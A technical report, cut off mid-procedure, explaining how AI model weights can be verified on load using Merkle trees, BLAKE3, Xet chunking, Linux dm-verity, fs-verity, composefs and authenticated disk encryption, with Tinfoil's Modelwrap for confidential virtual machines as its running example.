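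When one block changes, the publisher rehashes only that block and the four hash blocks above it, about 20 KB in all. This matters less for weights than for databases, since training a whole model further changes nearly every block, but it does help when a publisher retrains a few layers. If 5 GB of the model changes in place, one core can update the tree in about 2.5 seconds. The publisher should first check the old nodes it reuses against the old root, or a corrupted node could end up in the new tree. The saving also depends on the file keeping its layout, because one extra byte near the start shifts all the data after it and changes the digest of nearly every block.

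### One set of weights, many roots

Two people who build trees over the same weights get the same root only if they use the same block size, hash function, number of children per node and salt, a value that some tools add to the input of every hash. They must also group the files in the same way. Building a tree for each of 64 weight files gives 64 roots, while building one tree over a disk image gives a single root that also covers the file system's own records, such as file names and timestamps.

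Tinfoil's packaging tool, Modelwrap, makes the layout reproducible. It downloads one exact version of a model, checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums and puts the folder into a standard form. It then packs everything into an image in EROFS, a read-only Linux file system, and builds the tree over that image. This took 13 minutes and 25 seconds for the 554 GB model and is done once per version. A customer can run the tool on the same public model and compare root hashes, but must download the whole model to do so.

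A root hash identifies a file only together with the hash function, block size, number of children, salt, data size and layout, so the publisher has to state them too. These parameters need the same protection as the root, because an attacker who could change the stated size or depth could pass off digests as data.

### BLAKE3's built-in tree

BLAKE3 already fixes most of these choices, because it hashes its input as a Merkle tree and its ordinary digest is the root. iroh's *The new BLAKE3 hazmat API* explains that the function combines the digests of 1,024-byte chunks in pairs. The length of the input determines the tree's shape. In the copy of the code used by the compiler project LLVM, the left side of each split takes the largest power-of-two number of chunks that leaves at least one byte for the right. An example in *blake3 1.8.2* shows that with three chunks, the first two share a parent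 and the third joins them at the root, so the tree needs no padding nodes. BLAKE3 also marks inner nodes and the root with separate flags. The root flag prevents anyone from passing off a subtree's value as the digest of a shorter file.

A program that only needs the digest can discard the inner values, but it has to save them if it will check parts of the file later. *The Bao Spec* defines file formats that store the tree either mixed in with the data or in a separate file. For the 554 GB model, a full BLAKE3 tree has 541 million chunks and, at 64 bytes per parent node, takes up 34.6 GB. The *bao-tree* library can treat several chunks as one group and leave out the nodes inside it. With groups of 16 chunks, the tree shrinks to about 2.2 GB, and the checker recomputes each group's missing nodes from its 16 KiB of data.

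The root is the same for any group size, because the missing nodes are still part of the calculation. A user who has a file's BLAKE3 digest from a signed manifest can therefore build the tree from a good copy of the file and choose any group size. With an ordinary Merkle tree, the user must use the publisher's block size, because any other size gives a different root. Bao once used 4,096-byte chunks, according to an older specification included in *bao 0.13.1*, and its roots from that time don't match today's.

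### Xet: chunks that follow the content

Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, also builds trees from BLAKE3 digests, but it avoids the problem of one inserted byte shifting every later block. Denis (2026), in *XET*, gives the current specification, version 05 of an individual draft dated 29 June 2026, which is not an adopted standard. Xet chooses where to cut a file by running a 64-bit number h over its bytes:

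h_new = 2 × h_old + table[byte]  (mod 2^64)

Xet ends a chunk when the top 16 bits of h are all zero, which happens about once in 65,536 bytes. No chunk except the last may be shorter than 8 KiB, and none may be longer than 128 KiB. A byte drops out of h after 64 steps, so each cut depends mostly on the bytes just before it, and soon after an insertion the cuts fall at the same points in the data as before. Most chunks of an updated file are then unchanged, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says that only the modified parts of a checkpoint need uploading.

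The system hashes every chunk with BLAKE3 under one fixed public key and every inner node under another, so the same bytes hash differently as a chunk and as a node. Each inner node covers two to nine children and includes their sizes. A final hash under a third key gives the file hash. The file hash differs from both the SHA-256 digest and the plain BLAKE3 digest of the same file, so a user can't check it against either.

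Xet stores chunks in containers called xorbs, each with its own root hash. During a download, a client that needs only some of a xorb's chunks can't recompute that root, because it lacks the hashes of the others. The server response described in Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* lists xorb hashes, chunk ranges and expected lengths, but no chunk hashes, and the client's signed link covers only the listed byte ranges. The documented steps check only that the decompressed data has the right length. Denis recommends verifying hashes where possible but doesn't require it. Once the client has the complete file, it can compute the file hash and compare it with the one it requested.

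The same calculation works at load time. Hugging Face's *xet-data 1.5.2* includes a function that recomputes a local file's hash without contacting a server. It reads the entire file, finds the chunk boundaries again and returns only the final hash and the file size. Like other whole-file checks, this requires a loader to read the file a second time and leaves a gap between the check and use, during which the file could change. To check single chunks, a client would have to save their positions and digests during a first complete pass and verify that list against the file hash. At the average chunk size, the digests for the 554 GB model would take up about 270 MB.

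A file can also download while a program is loading it, since *hf-mount* fetches each part only when the program first reads it. The client still can't check any part against the file hash until it has fetched the whole file.

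## Checking every disk read with dm-verity

A Merkle tree lets software check a single block of a file, but ordinary loaders have no code for doing so. Linux can do the checking below the loader with dm-verity, a part of the kernel that sits between the disk and the file system. It hashes each block read from the disk and passes the block on only if the hash matches the tree. The loader opens and reads its files as usual. The first dm-verity on-disk format comes from Chromium OS, and Tinfoil notes that Android's verified boot has checked blocks this way since 2013.

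### A checked device on top of an unchecked disk

Linux presents a disk to the file system as a block device, a sequence of numbered blocks of equal size. The device mapper, the "dm" in dm-verity, can create new block devices that take their contents from existing ones. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, a verity device is read-only and takes its data from one device and its hash tree from another, or from a later part of the same one. Whoever creates it supplies the block sizes, the number of data blocks, the hash function, the salt and the root hash. The kernel relies on all these values, so they have to come from a protected source. The disk may hold a header that lists them, but the kernel never reads it. The tool that sets up the device has to check the header.

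The file system sits on top of the verity device, so the check covers everything on the volume, including file names, the tokenizer, the configuration files and the file system's own metadata. A malicious host therefore can't attack the kernel with a malformed file system, because the kernel checks the metadata before interpreting it. Likewise, the loader starts parsing the first weight file long before the last one arrives, but it only parses bytes that have passed the check.

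### One read in order

Suppose a loader touches an address in a memory-mapped weight file, and the data isn't in memory yet.

1. The file system works out which blocks of the verity device hold the data. It usually requests the blocks after them too, because the kernel reads ahead.
2. dm-verity forwards the request to the underlying disk, and the data arrives in pages that the kernel has set aside in the page cache. In a confidential virtual machine it lands in the bounce buffer first, and the kernel copies it into private memory before it treats the disk request as complete.
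3. For each 4,096-byte block, dm-verity looks up the expected digest in the lowest level of the tree. If it has already verified the hash block that contains this digest and still has it in memory, it uses that copy. Otherwise it works down from the root and checks every hash block on the path that it hasn't verified yet.
4. It hashes the salt and the data block together and compares the result with the expected digest.
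5. If all the blocks in the request match, the kernel marks the pages as valid and the loader continues.

*dm-verity* (Biggers, 2025), a patch that speeds up these checks, reworked the code behind the last three steps, and the order here follows that code. The kernel hashes the private copy from step 2 and the loader gets that same copy, so a malicious host gains nothing by changing the bounce buffer afterwards.

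Step 3 adds little overhead for weights, because loaders read mostly from front to back and rarely need a new hash block. If the kernel drops a hash block from memory and later needs it, it rereads the block from disk and verifies it again.

### What happens after a mismatch

By default, a read that includes a bad block fails with an input/output error. A loader that called the read function gets an error code, but one that uses memory mapping has made no call that could return a code, so the kernel sends it a bus-error signal, which normally ends the program. In both cases the bad block never reaches the loader, though thousands of good tensors may already be on the GPU.

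The kernel documentation lists options that change this behaviour:

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| ignore_corruption | The kernel logs the bad block and delivers it anyway |
| restart_on_corruption | The machine restarts |
| panic_on_corruption | The kernel panics |
| restart_on_error, panic_on_error | The same two responses when an I/O error occurs |
| use_fec_from_device | The kernel tries to repair the block from stored parity data |
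| check_at_most_once | The kernel checks each data block only the first time it reads it |

A panic is the stricter choice for operating-system files, since a machine with a damaged system disk shouldn't keep running. Microsoft describes this behaviour for the system images of Confidential Containers, a project that runs containers inside confidential virtual machines. For a volume that holds only weights, the ordinary error is usually enough, because the load fails but the machine keeps running and can report why. If the damage is permanent, restarting can cause an endless loop, which the documentation warns other software has to prevent.

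Repair helps against worn flash cells. With two parity bytes for every 253 bytes of data, a common setting, the parity for the 554 GB model takes up about 4.4 GB, roughly as much as the hash tree. The kernel hashes a repaired block before delivering it, so an attacker can't get altered data past the check by tampering with the parity.

ignore_corruption turns the whole mechanism into a log file. Anyone who can add that one option can feed the loader arbitrary weights under the correct root hash, so the launch measurement has to cover the code that sets up the device as well as the root hash.

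The last option, check_at_most_once, checks each block only the first time it is read. It is meant for devices with little memory or processing power, and it detects changes made while the machine was off but not those made while it is running. It would be a poor choice for weights. A normal load reads each block once, so the option would skip few checks, and it would not protect against a malicious host that returns altered data on a second read.

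An operator can also query the device's status, which is V as long as every check has passed and C after any failure. The status covers only blocks that have already been read, so the operator has to read the whole volume in advance to find a damaged block before a load fails halfway.

### Verified data in the page cache

dm-verity checks a block on its way from the disk into memory. After that the data stays in the page cache, and the kernel serves later reads from there without involving dm-verity. If a second process opens the same weight file a minute later, it gets the cached pages with no new check.

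Only memory protection now keeps those pages intact. Ordinary programs can't change them because the volume is read-only, but on an ordinary machine, kernel software and memory errors still can. In a confidential virtual machine, the host can't access the pages. The virtual machine's own kernel can write to them, but the launch measurement covers that kernel.

If the kernel evicts a page, the next access reads it from disk again, and dm-verity checks it again. The check therefore still works when a model is larger than host memory, whereas a start-up script never checks the second read. Evictions matter in practice for Tinfoil's customers. An example in Tinfoil's *Model weights* gives a virtual machine 64 GB of memory for a 62.6 GB model image, which leaves little room for anything else.

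Loaders that bypass the page cache, such as the one in *ServerlessLLM*, also read through the verity device, and the kernel checks the data in the loader's own buffer. The kernel can't check data transferred straight from the drive to the GPU, because the CPU never holds the data it would need to hash.

Therefore, dm-verity closes the gap between checking the weights and using them as they move from disk to host memory. The gap remains for the transfer from host memory to the GPU, which dm-verity does not check.

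### Modelwrap: from a Hugging Face commit to a root hash

Tinfoil's Modelwrap applies dm-verity to model weights. Tinfoil reasons that weights resemble operating-system images because they are large, nobody writes to them while the machine runs, and a customer needs to know exactly which version is in use.

Modelwrap starts with one exact commit of a Hugging Face repository, since a name like "main" can point to different files later. Its images use the EROFS file system, which Android's system firmware and several container runtimes also use. veritysetup, the standard tool for dm-verity, builds the hash tree and prints the root hash.

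A different version of the EROFS tool might arrange the files differently and so produce a different root hash. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) therefore packs the files in a container image with a fixed digest, which fixes the tool versions. A user can also run the packer with locally installed tools, but then the result depends on which versions are installed. Tinfoil numbers each specification of file layout and tools so that a customer can still reproduce an old image after the packing method changes.

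The salt must also be reproducible. Modelwrap uses the SHA-256 digest of the model's name and commit, so identical files published under two names have different root hashes.

A short reference identifies the finished image. For one version of Google's Gemma 4 31B, it contains the root hash, which begins 0900ca6b, followed by the number 62578683904 and an identifier. The number is the position where the hash area starts, which is also the exact size of the data, about 15.3 million blocks. The machine that opens the image takes the size from this reference, derives the salt from the model's name and commit, and has the hash function and block sizes built in. The packer writes the usual header to the disk, but the machine skips it, so the host can't use it to supply a false size or hash-tree depth.

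### From the root hash to the launch measurement

The root hash isn't a secret, but it must reach the virtual machine unchanged. *SNPGuard* (2024), a set of open-source tools for AMD's confidential virtual machines, solves this for the system disk by passing the hash on the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers.

Tinfoil's blog post describes the same arrangement for weights. In its documentation, the command line instead holds only the SHA-256 digest of a configuration file, which lists the root hash of each model, the container images and the command that starts the inference server. During boot, the virtual machine checks the file against that digest, sets up the verity device with the root hash from the file, mounts the volume read-only and starts the server. The boot process also checks the signed evidence from each GPU and stops if the check fails.

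A customer can follow the chain in the other direction, starting from the attestation report. If the report contains the expected launch measurement, the machine started with the expected kernel, boot code and command line. That boot code accepts only a configuration file with the right digest, and the file contains one particular root hash. Every successful read from the volume must then return the bytes that Tinfoil packed, unless someone has found a collision in SHA-256. The report proves this before the machine has read any weights, because it concerns what the machine can read from that volume. If the host swaps the disk, the measurement stays the same and the load fails.

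These checks enforce whatever root hash is in the configuration file. Tinfoil's service generates the reference and the customer copies it into the file, so mistaken or dishonest packing would produce a wrong root hash that the machine would then enforce. A customer can rule this out by rebuilding the image and comparing root hashes, but otherwise has to trust Tinfoil's packing.

For private weights, the publisher builds the disk image and customers see only its root hash. They can use the hash to check that the model hasn't changed from one day to the next, but not to find out what the model is.

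### The loader has to read from that volume

Suppose a configuration file lists the correct root hash for Kimi K2, but the start command points the inference server at a much smaller model inside the container image. The verity device works and the attestation report is genuine, but customers get answers from the wrong model. dm-verity can't prevent this, because the server never reads from the volume it checks.

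In Tinfoil's system, the start command is in the same configuration file as the root hash, so the measurement covers both. The command names a directory whose path includes the root hash:

`--model /tinfoil/mpk/mpk-<root hash>`

A customer who inspects the file should see this path and a fixed digest for the container image. They also have to trust or inspect the software in that image, because that software could ignore its arguments and download other weights. The options in the start command also matter, because an inference server may be able to convert correct weights to a less precise number format as it loads them.

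A server also bypasses the dm-verity check if it loads its weights, or a later modification to them, from writable storage. Tinfoil, for example, lets customers attach encrypted volumes that persist between starts. The measurement doesn't cover the contents of these volumes, and the host can replace a volume with an older copy.

In Tinfoil's shared service, the customer's software verifies a router, which in turn verifies the machine that runs the model. The router has a fixed list that maps each model name to a repository of configuration files, and it accepts machines that match the repository's latest release. A new release can therefore change the root hash without any change to the router. Tinfoil records every release in a public log, and the router reports which one it has verified. A customer who wants an exact version of the weights has to check that the reported release is the one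 they expect, because a successful connection shows only that the machine matches the latest release.

### What Tinfoil measured

The company's own figures are the only published ones for dm-verity on model weights that turned up in a search. They cover three models.

| Model | Size | Time to build the image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 min 5 s |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 min 25 s |

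The two larger builds ran at 0.75 and 0.69 GB/s, and Tinfoil attributes most of the time to writing the image and computing hashes.

Tinfoil measured loading time by reading all of a model's files with an empty page cache, so that every block came from the disk and was checked. On fast NVMe drives, this took about 80% longer than without dm-verity. Tinfoil calls this the worst case, though it is normal for a machine that has just started. Once the weights are on the GPU, dm-verity doesn't slow requests.

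A slowdown of 80% is larger than hashing speeds alone would suggest. Five cores with hash instructions can hash 10 GB/s, and dm-verity can check blocks from different disk requests on different cores. With enough requests under way, checking would overlap almost completely with reading. But a reader has to wait for the disk to return its data and then for the kernel to hash it, so when few requests are under way, the disk is idle for part of that time. This idle time probably causes much of the slowdown, which suggests that loaders with many parallel reads would slow down less.

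Tinfoil's 80% longer loading time corresponds to a 44% loss of bandwidth, which is within the range measured on a related system. Sommer and colleagues tested encryption combined with a SHA-256 integrity check for each block in a confidential virtual machine. This reduced read bandwidth by 37 to 56%, on top of the 10 to 23% of throughput that the confidential machine had already lost in ordinary disk access. The comparison is loose because their system also decrypts the data.

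*Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (2026) reports much smaller overhead for dm-integrity, a related kernel component that stores a checksum for each piece of a writable disk. In one set of tests, dm-integrity added about 13% overhead compared with the plain ext4 file system, and it did not slow workloads dominated by reads. Those tests involve many small operations on files that may already be in memory. Loading weights is closer to one long read of data that has never been in memory, so Sommer and colleagues' figures are the better guide.

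### Two hashes in the time of one

Tinfoil expects to recover part of the lost time with Linux 6.19, which it credits with a 35% improvement in reads with an empty cache. The figure comes from Biggers's October 2025 patch. Biggers (2024) had described the idea behind the patch in *Optimize dm-verity and fsverity using multibuffer hashing*, noting that many processors can hash two equal-length messages in about the time they need for one.

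They can do this because hashing one message with SHA-256 leaves a core partly idle. Each step needs the result of the one before it, and a hash instruction takes several clock cycles to finish. The core could start other hash instructions during those cycles, but with only one message, none are ready to run. If the program alternates between two independent messages, the core can work on one while it waits for the other.

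dm-verity suits this trick well. All its data blocks have the same length, and the same salt comes before each of them, so both computations can start from one saved state. The new code collects two blocks, hashes them together and then compares each digest with its expected value. It still hashes the tree's own blocks one at a time, since there are far fewer of them. For 4,096-byte messages, Biggers (2024), in *crypto*, reported a gain in hashing speed of 84% on AMD's Zen 1 processors and 98% on Zen 4.

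The gain for a complete read is smaller because the disk is no faster. Biggers saw roughly 35% more throughput on both ARM and x86 processors, but cautioned that the gain is hard to measure because it varies a lot between runs. The code applies only to SHA-256 and only on processors for which the kernel has an optimized version. Modelwrap uses SHA-256, so its existing images can benefit from a newer kernel without being rebuilt or changing their root hashes.

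A single SHA-256 digest of a whole file can't gain anything here, because there is no second message to work on.

### The running example

The estimates in the table start from two storage speeds, an assumed 10 GB/s and the 6.56 GB/s measured in a confidential virtual machine. Each is adjusted for Tinfoil's slowdown, then for Biggers's gain. The results are rough because the slowdown and gain ratios come from other machines.

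| | Storage at 10 GB/s | Storage at 6.56 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 55 s | 84 s |
| dm-verity | 100 s | 152 s |
| dm-verity with paired hashing | 74 s | 113 s |

The two ratios are roughly consistent. If the check adds 44 seconds to a 55-second read, and paired hashing halves that added time, the total is about 77 seconds, close to the 74 in the table.

Hashing the files first and loading them afterwards took 66 seconds on five cores if the page cache could hold the whole model, and about 111 if it could hold none of it. dm-verity isn't clearly faster, and with enough memory it is slower than the separate pass even on the improved kernel. But the separate pass leaves up to a minute in which the files can change before they are loaded, a gap that dm-verity avoids. On slow storage, where one core can hash faster than the data arrives, most of the time dm-verity spends hashing should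 overlap with waiting for the disk.

### New versions and disk space

Every new version of a model needs a new image and a new root hash, even if the publisher only fixed a typo in the tokenizer's configuration. At Tinfoil's speed, the build takes 13 minutes for the example. Tinfoil's update command downloads only the files that have changed, which on a slow network saves more time than the build takes. The new root hash then goes into the configuration file, which changes the file's digest, the kernel command line and the launch measurement. The operator therefore has to publish a new release and redeploy the machine, and can't switch to new weights under the old measurement.

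Tinfoil keeps the weights on a separate volume, rather than in the virtual machine's system image, so that one image can serve many models and a security update to the system doesn't require repacking half a terabyte of weights.

The image of the 554 GB model takes up about 558 GB with its hash tree. The packing job also keeps the downloaded files on the host until the operator deletes the job, which brings one version to about 1.1 TB. When changing versions, operators have to keep the old image until the new release is running, and Tinfoil's software will not delete an image that a machine still uses. Each host can build the same image from the public files, so operators don't have to send images across the network. They can also copy an image by an insecure route, since a damaged copy fails the check.

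### Other deployments

COCOON, a network that pays GPU owners in cryptocurrency for running AI models, also checks weights with dm-verity. Its machines use TDX, Intel's version of confidential virtual machines. COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing* says, as Tinfoil does, that weights need a separate mechanism because models are too large to include in the hardware's measurements. A build script downloads a Hugging Face commit, packs it into a reproducible tar archive and computes a root hash, which becomes part of the model's full name. According to COCOON's *Downloads* page, anyone can run the script and compare the resulting name with the published one. COCOON also lists the hashes of supported models in a blockchain registry, though its own team currently decides what to include.

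COCOON appears to link the model's root hash to the measurement less strongly than Tinfoil does. COCOON's *TDX and Guest Images* explains that the hardware measures the command line, which includes the root hash of the *system* disk, and that the boot code adds the digest of a fixed configuration. A second set of settings, the runtime variables, is not measured. The model's root hash appears to reach the machine as one of these variables, although another passage attributes the protection of the model to the measured configuration. Passing the hash as a variable can still be safe if the measured software sets up the verity device with the hash it received and reports that same hash to clients. A host that supplies a different hash then only causes the machine to report a different model. The proof depends on this software being correct, and a client has to compare the reported hash with the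 registry, because the measurement is the same for every model.

COCOON currently runs one GPU per virtual machine, and several virtual machines on a host can share one archive. Sharing saves disk space but doesn't reduce hashing, because each virtual machine has its own page cache and must check everything it reads.

Other services use dm-verity for the system disk. The AI service Confer puts the root hash of its image on the measured command line. The image includes the inference server vLLM, but the list of its contents doesn't mention weights. zkSecurity's *phala dstack*, an audit of another platform for confidential virtual machines, also shows the system disk's root hash on the command line. In such systems the customer knows which inference server is running, but needs a separate check to know which model it has loaded.

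## Checking single files with fs-verity, and encrypted weights with authentication tags

With dm-verity, every new version of a model needs a new disk image, even if only one file has changed. Linux's fs-verity feature can instead keep a separate Merkle tree for each file on an ordinary writable file system. It works on ext4, f2fs and btrfs.

### Turning on fs-verity for a file

An operator copies a weight file to the disk as usual. A program then asks the kernel to enable fs-verity on it, specifying the hash function, block size and an optional salt. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page, the kernel refuses if any process has the file open for writing. Otherwise it reads the whole file, builds the tree and marks the file as a verity file. If something interrupts the build, the file stays as it was.

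From then on, nobody can write to the file or shorten it, whatever its permissions allow. To change the contents, an operator has to create a new file. On ext4 and f2fs, the kernel stores the tree past the end of the file, where ordinary programs can't see it. With the recommended settings, the tree is about 1/127 of the file's size, so the tree for the 554 GB model takes up 4.36 GB, the same as with dm-verity.

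Copying the file doesn't copy its hash tree, and the kernel doesn't accept a prebuilt tree downloaded with the file. Each server that installs the model therefore has to hash all 554 GB once. This takes 277 seconds on one core, or about 55 seconds if the server hashes five or more files at a time.

### The file digest

Since a root hash identifies a file only together with the file's size and the tree's settings, fs-verity adds one more hash. The kernel puts all of these values in a 256-byte record, the descriptor, and hashes it:

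file digest = H(descriptor)

A program can ask the kernel for a file's fs-verity digest, which takes the same time for a file of any size because the kernel doesn't read the data. The digest determines which data later reads can return, but it doesn't show that the disk still holds that data. If the descriptor is correct but the weights are damaged, the program still gets the correct digest, and the kernel detects the damage only when the loader reads the bad block.

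The fs-verity file digest also differs from the SHA-256 digest that Hugging Face shows for the same file. An operator can check a download against the published SHA-256 digest, then compute the fs-verity digest from that copy. The fs-verity calculation is the same on every file system, so the operator can use the result as the reference value on every server.

### Reading a protected file

The kernel checks each block after it arrives in the page cache and before any program can read it, much as dm-verity does. A mismatch causes an input/output error, or a bus-error signal if the loader uses memory mapping. If the kernel evicts a page and later rereads it, it checks the page again, so a malicious drive can't substitute other data.

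Fast loaders such as the one in *ServerlessLLM* use direct I/O to bypass the page cache. They can still do this under dm-verity, but on an fs-verity file the kernel turns direct I/O requests into ordinary cached reads. The kernel still checks the data, but the loader probably loses much of the speed it gained from the bypass.

Few measurements exist of how much fs-verity slows reads. Biggers (2025), in *fsverity*, reports that paired hashing gives the same gain of roughly 35% as it does for dm-verity. Torvalds, who maintains Linux, merged the fs-verity change before the dm-verity one. The gain is relative to the older code, and a search found no published figure for the total slowdown on weight files. Since both features hash the same amount of data in blocks of the same size, the dm-verity estimates of 100 seconds before the change and 74 after it are the best available guide.

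### What can still change around the file

fs-verity protects the contents of one file and nothing else. A talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, FOSDEM's *ComposeFS*, lists what an attacker can still change, including permissions, ownership and the directory structure. In a model folder, someone with write access could swap the names of two weight files, delete the configuration or put an ordinary file in place of a protected one. They could also enable fs-verity on a tampered file, which would then have a perfectly valid tree.

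Some trusted program therefore has to compare each digest with a reference value and reject any file without fs-verity. A loader could do this itself. For each name in a signed manifest, it would open the file, get the digest, compare it and then read the weights through the same open file. If a separate script compared the digest and closed the file, an attacker could put another file under that name before the loader opened it.

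Unlike dm-verity, fs-verity doesn't check the file system's metadata before the kernel interprets it, so a malicious host can use malformed metadata to attack the kernel of a confidential virtual machine. The kernel documentation recommends dm-verity for read-only file systems and fs-verity for files that must be stored on a writable one.

### Comparing digests with IMA

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), another part of the Linux kernel, can do the comparison for the whole system. An administrator writes a policy that selects files and determines what happens when a program opens them. IMA can record the files' digests for someone else to inspect, or it can block access to files that lack a valid signature, which is called appraisal. The signature is stored in an extended attribute, a small labelled record attached to the file.

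The OSTree project, which manages versioned operating-system files, notes that IMA reads the entire file on access by default. For an 8.66 GB weight file, hashing takes more than four seconds on one core before the loader gets its first byte. IMA can instead take the digest from fs-verity, which is almost instant, and fs-verity then checks the data as the loader reads it.

IMA signatures, like other signatures on single files, don't prevent an attacker from swapping two signed weight files or restoring an older signed version. The policy for Integrity Policy Enforcement, a related kernel component, can list exact fs-verity digests, which excludes old versions but still doesn't tie each digest to a file name.

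fs-verity has its own signature check too, but the kernel documentation advises great care with it. It doesn't force files to use fs-verity in the first place, and it trusts the same set of keys for every file on the system.

### Protecting the whole folder with composefs

composefs protects the file names and the folder structure as well. It keeps the weight files in an object store, a directory in which each file's name comes from the hash of its contents. A small EROFS image holds the visible folder, with its names and permissions. For each file, docs.rs' *composefs 0.7.0* explains, the image also contains the expected fs-verity digest and a pointer to the stored file.

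Overlayfs is a Linux file system that combines several directories into one. When a loader opens a weight file by name, overlayfs looks up the file's entry in the image, finds the stored file, and compares its fs-verity digest with the one recorded in the entry. If they differ, the read fails. If they match but the data is damaged, fs-verity stops the read at the damaged block.

The image is itself a file with fs-verity enabled, as the Linux news site LWN describes, so its digest commits to every name and byte in the model folder. A confidential virtual machine can carry this single digest on its kernel command line, as it would a dm-verity root hash.

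The digest check also depends on a mount option. Larsson, who wrote the overlayfs patches, gave this option three settings, "off" (the default), "on" and "require". The setup in *sealing with composefs* (2026) uses "require". A launch measurement therefore has to cover the code that mounts the folder as well as the digest.

### Replacing one file out of 100

Suppose the 554 GB model consists of 100 weight files of 5.54 GB each, and the publisher retrains a few layers that are all stored in one file.

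The operator copies the new file to the server and enables fs-verity on it, which takes about 2.8 seconds of hashing on one core. The other 99 files and their trees don't change. If the server uses a manifest, one entry changes and the publisher signs the manifest again. With composefs, the operator builds a new image of the folder, which is small because it contains no weights.

With dm-verity, a tool such as Modelwrap packs all 100 files again and hashes the whole image. If the new file has the same size and position as the old one, a tool could save work by copying the old image and updating only the affected blocks and their part of the hash tree. It would still have to write a second full image if the old one is in use.

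| | fs-verity with composefs | New dm-verity image |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to write | 5.54 GB | 554 GB |
| Hashing on one core | 2.8 s | 277 s |
| Disk space for both versions, with trees | 564 GB | 1,117 GB |
| Digest to approve | new image digest | new root hash |

Versions in the same object store share their unchanged files in the page cache as well as on the disk, so the saving continues when the server loads the new version. If the operator restarts only the inference server and the machine has enough memory, the loader reads the one changed file from the disk and finds the other 99 in memory, already checked. A new dm-verity device, by contrast, starts with nothing in the cache. A confidential virtual machine loses its cached files if it reboots, which it must do if the approved digest is on its command line.

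For the first installation, though, dm-verity has the advantage, because one machine can build the image and send it to a hundred servers. With fs-verity, every server has to build the hash trees itself.

### Encryption that detects changes

A publisher that wants to keep its weights secret has to encrypt them on the disk, and some forms of encryption also detect changes. Ordinary disk encryption does not, because its output is the same size as its input, which leaves no room for a check value. *Data integrity protection with dm-integrity and dm-crypt*, the original proposal for the Linux feature described below, notes that the only sign of corruption is that the decrypted data looks like garbage.

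Corrupted data is hard to recognise in model weights. If an attacker changes one bit of data encrypted with AES-XTS, a common disk encryption method, the 16-byte block containing that bit decrypts to random values. In a model with 4-bit parameters, that block holds 32 parameters. Any random value is a valid parameter, so the model still loads and runs.

Authenticated encryption adds a short tag to each piece of data:

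- (C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, A, M)
- Decrypt(K, N, A, C, T) = M, or failure

K is the secret key, M is the data, and N is a nonce, a number that the publisher never uses twice with the same key. C is the encrypted data and T is the tag, usually 16 bytes long. The tag also covers A, extra information that doesn't need encrypting. An attacker who changes C without knowing K can do little better than guess a matching tag, so successful decryption shows that somebody with the key produced exactly this data.

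A loader must not use any data before checking its tag, so if the whole model had one tag, the loader couldn't use any of it until it had read all of it. Publishers therefore encrypt the model in chunks, each with its own tag. The associated data A should include each chunk's position, because otherwise an attacker could swap two chunks and both tags would still pass. The format also has to fix the number of chunks, or an attacker could drop the last ones without being detected.

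AES-GCM, the most common method, is usually faster than SHA-256 on processors with AES instructions. At an assumed 4 GB/s, one core would decrypt and check the 554 GB model in 139 seconds, and three cores could keep up with storage at 10 GB/s. A publisher that needs secrecy has to do most of this work anyway. The data is also decrypted on its way to the loader, so the loader receives the same bytes that passed the check. In a confidential virtual machine, the software must first copy the encrypted data out of the bounce buffer, just as it must before hashing.

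### Sector tags in dm-crypt and dm-integrity

Linux offers authenticated encryption for whole volumes through two device-mapper components. dm-crypt encrypts each sector and produces its tag, and dm-integrity provides space for the tag on the disk. *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption Extended Version* (Brož, Patočka and Matyáš, 2018) describes the design, which needs no special drives and has been in Linux since version 4.12. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-integrity* page, if an attacker modifies the volume, the reader gets an input/output error instead of random data.

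dm-integrity alternates runs of data with areas for tags. The space they take depends on the sector size. With 16-byte tags, the 554 GB model needs 17.3 GB of them at 512 bytes per sector, the default, and 2.2 GB at 4,096 bytes, the largest size available. Storing a 12-byte nonce with each tag would raise the second figure to 3.8 GB. A file format with 1 MiB chunks would need only about 8.5 MB for its tags.

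By default, dm-integrity writes everything twice, first to a journal and then to its final place, so that a crash can't leave a sector with a tag that doesn't match it. For weights, this slows down only installation.

dm-integrity can also work without encryption. With a simple checksum it catches only accidents, because an attacker can compute a new checksum for altered data. With a keyed hash it stops attackers who lack the key.

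### Replaying old sectors

A sector tag shows that a sector is genuine, but not that it is current. Suppose an operator installs version 1 of a model on an encrypted volume and later overwrites it with version 2. A malicious host that kept a copy of the volume can restore some of the old sectors with their old tags. These sectors decrypt without an error, and the machine runs an untested mixture of the two versions. *dm-x*, a proposal for a Linux block device that resists this attack, says that dm-integrity is vulnerable because it protects blocks individually. dm-integrity has no root hash that covers all the blocks.

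A Merkle tree over the volume prevents replay, but every write to the volume has to update the tree. *On Scalable Integrity Checking for Secure Cloud Disks* (2024) found that a balanced binary tree reduced throughput by nearly 60% on a 16 MB disk and by 75% on a 4 TB disk, compared with encryption without integrity protection. *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (2025) found that even a newer tree design reduced throughput by 67% in one test.

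These losses are weak evidence of how much verification would slow weight loading. Only 1% of the operations in the first test were reads, and *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* observes that caching largely hides the overhead of verification when a workload is mostly reads.

Weights also allow a lower-overhead defence, because nobody changes them in place. If the publisher encrypts every version with a new key, each key has only one version of each sector, and old sectors fail the tag check under the new key. The machine must request the key for one exact version. Otherwise, the host could restore the complete old volume and let the machine fetch the old key.

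### Delivering encrypted weights to an attested machine

The encryption key has to reach the virtual machine without passing through the host's hands. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by an AI security company and the developer of Claude, sets out a procedure:

1. The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. A key service holds a second key, which encrypts the data key.
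2. The protected machine starts and copies the encrypted weights from storage.
3. It sends the key service the encrypted data key and an attestation document, which includes a public key that the machine has just generated.
4. The key service verifies the document, decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the machine's public key.
5. The machine recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

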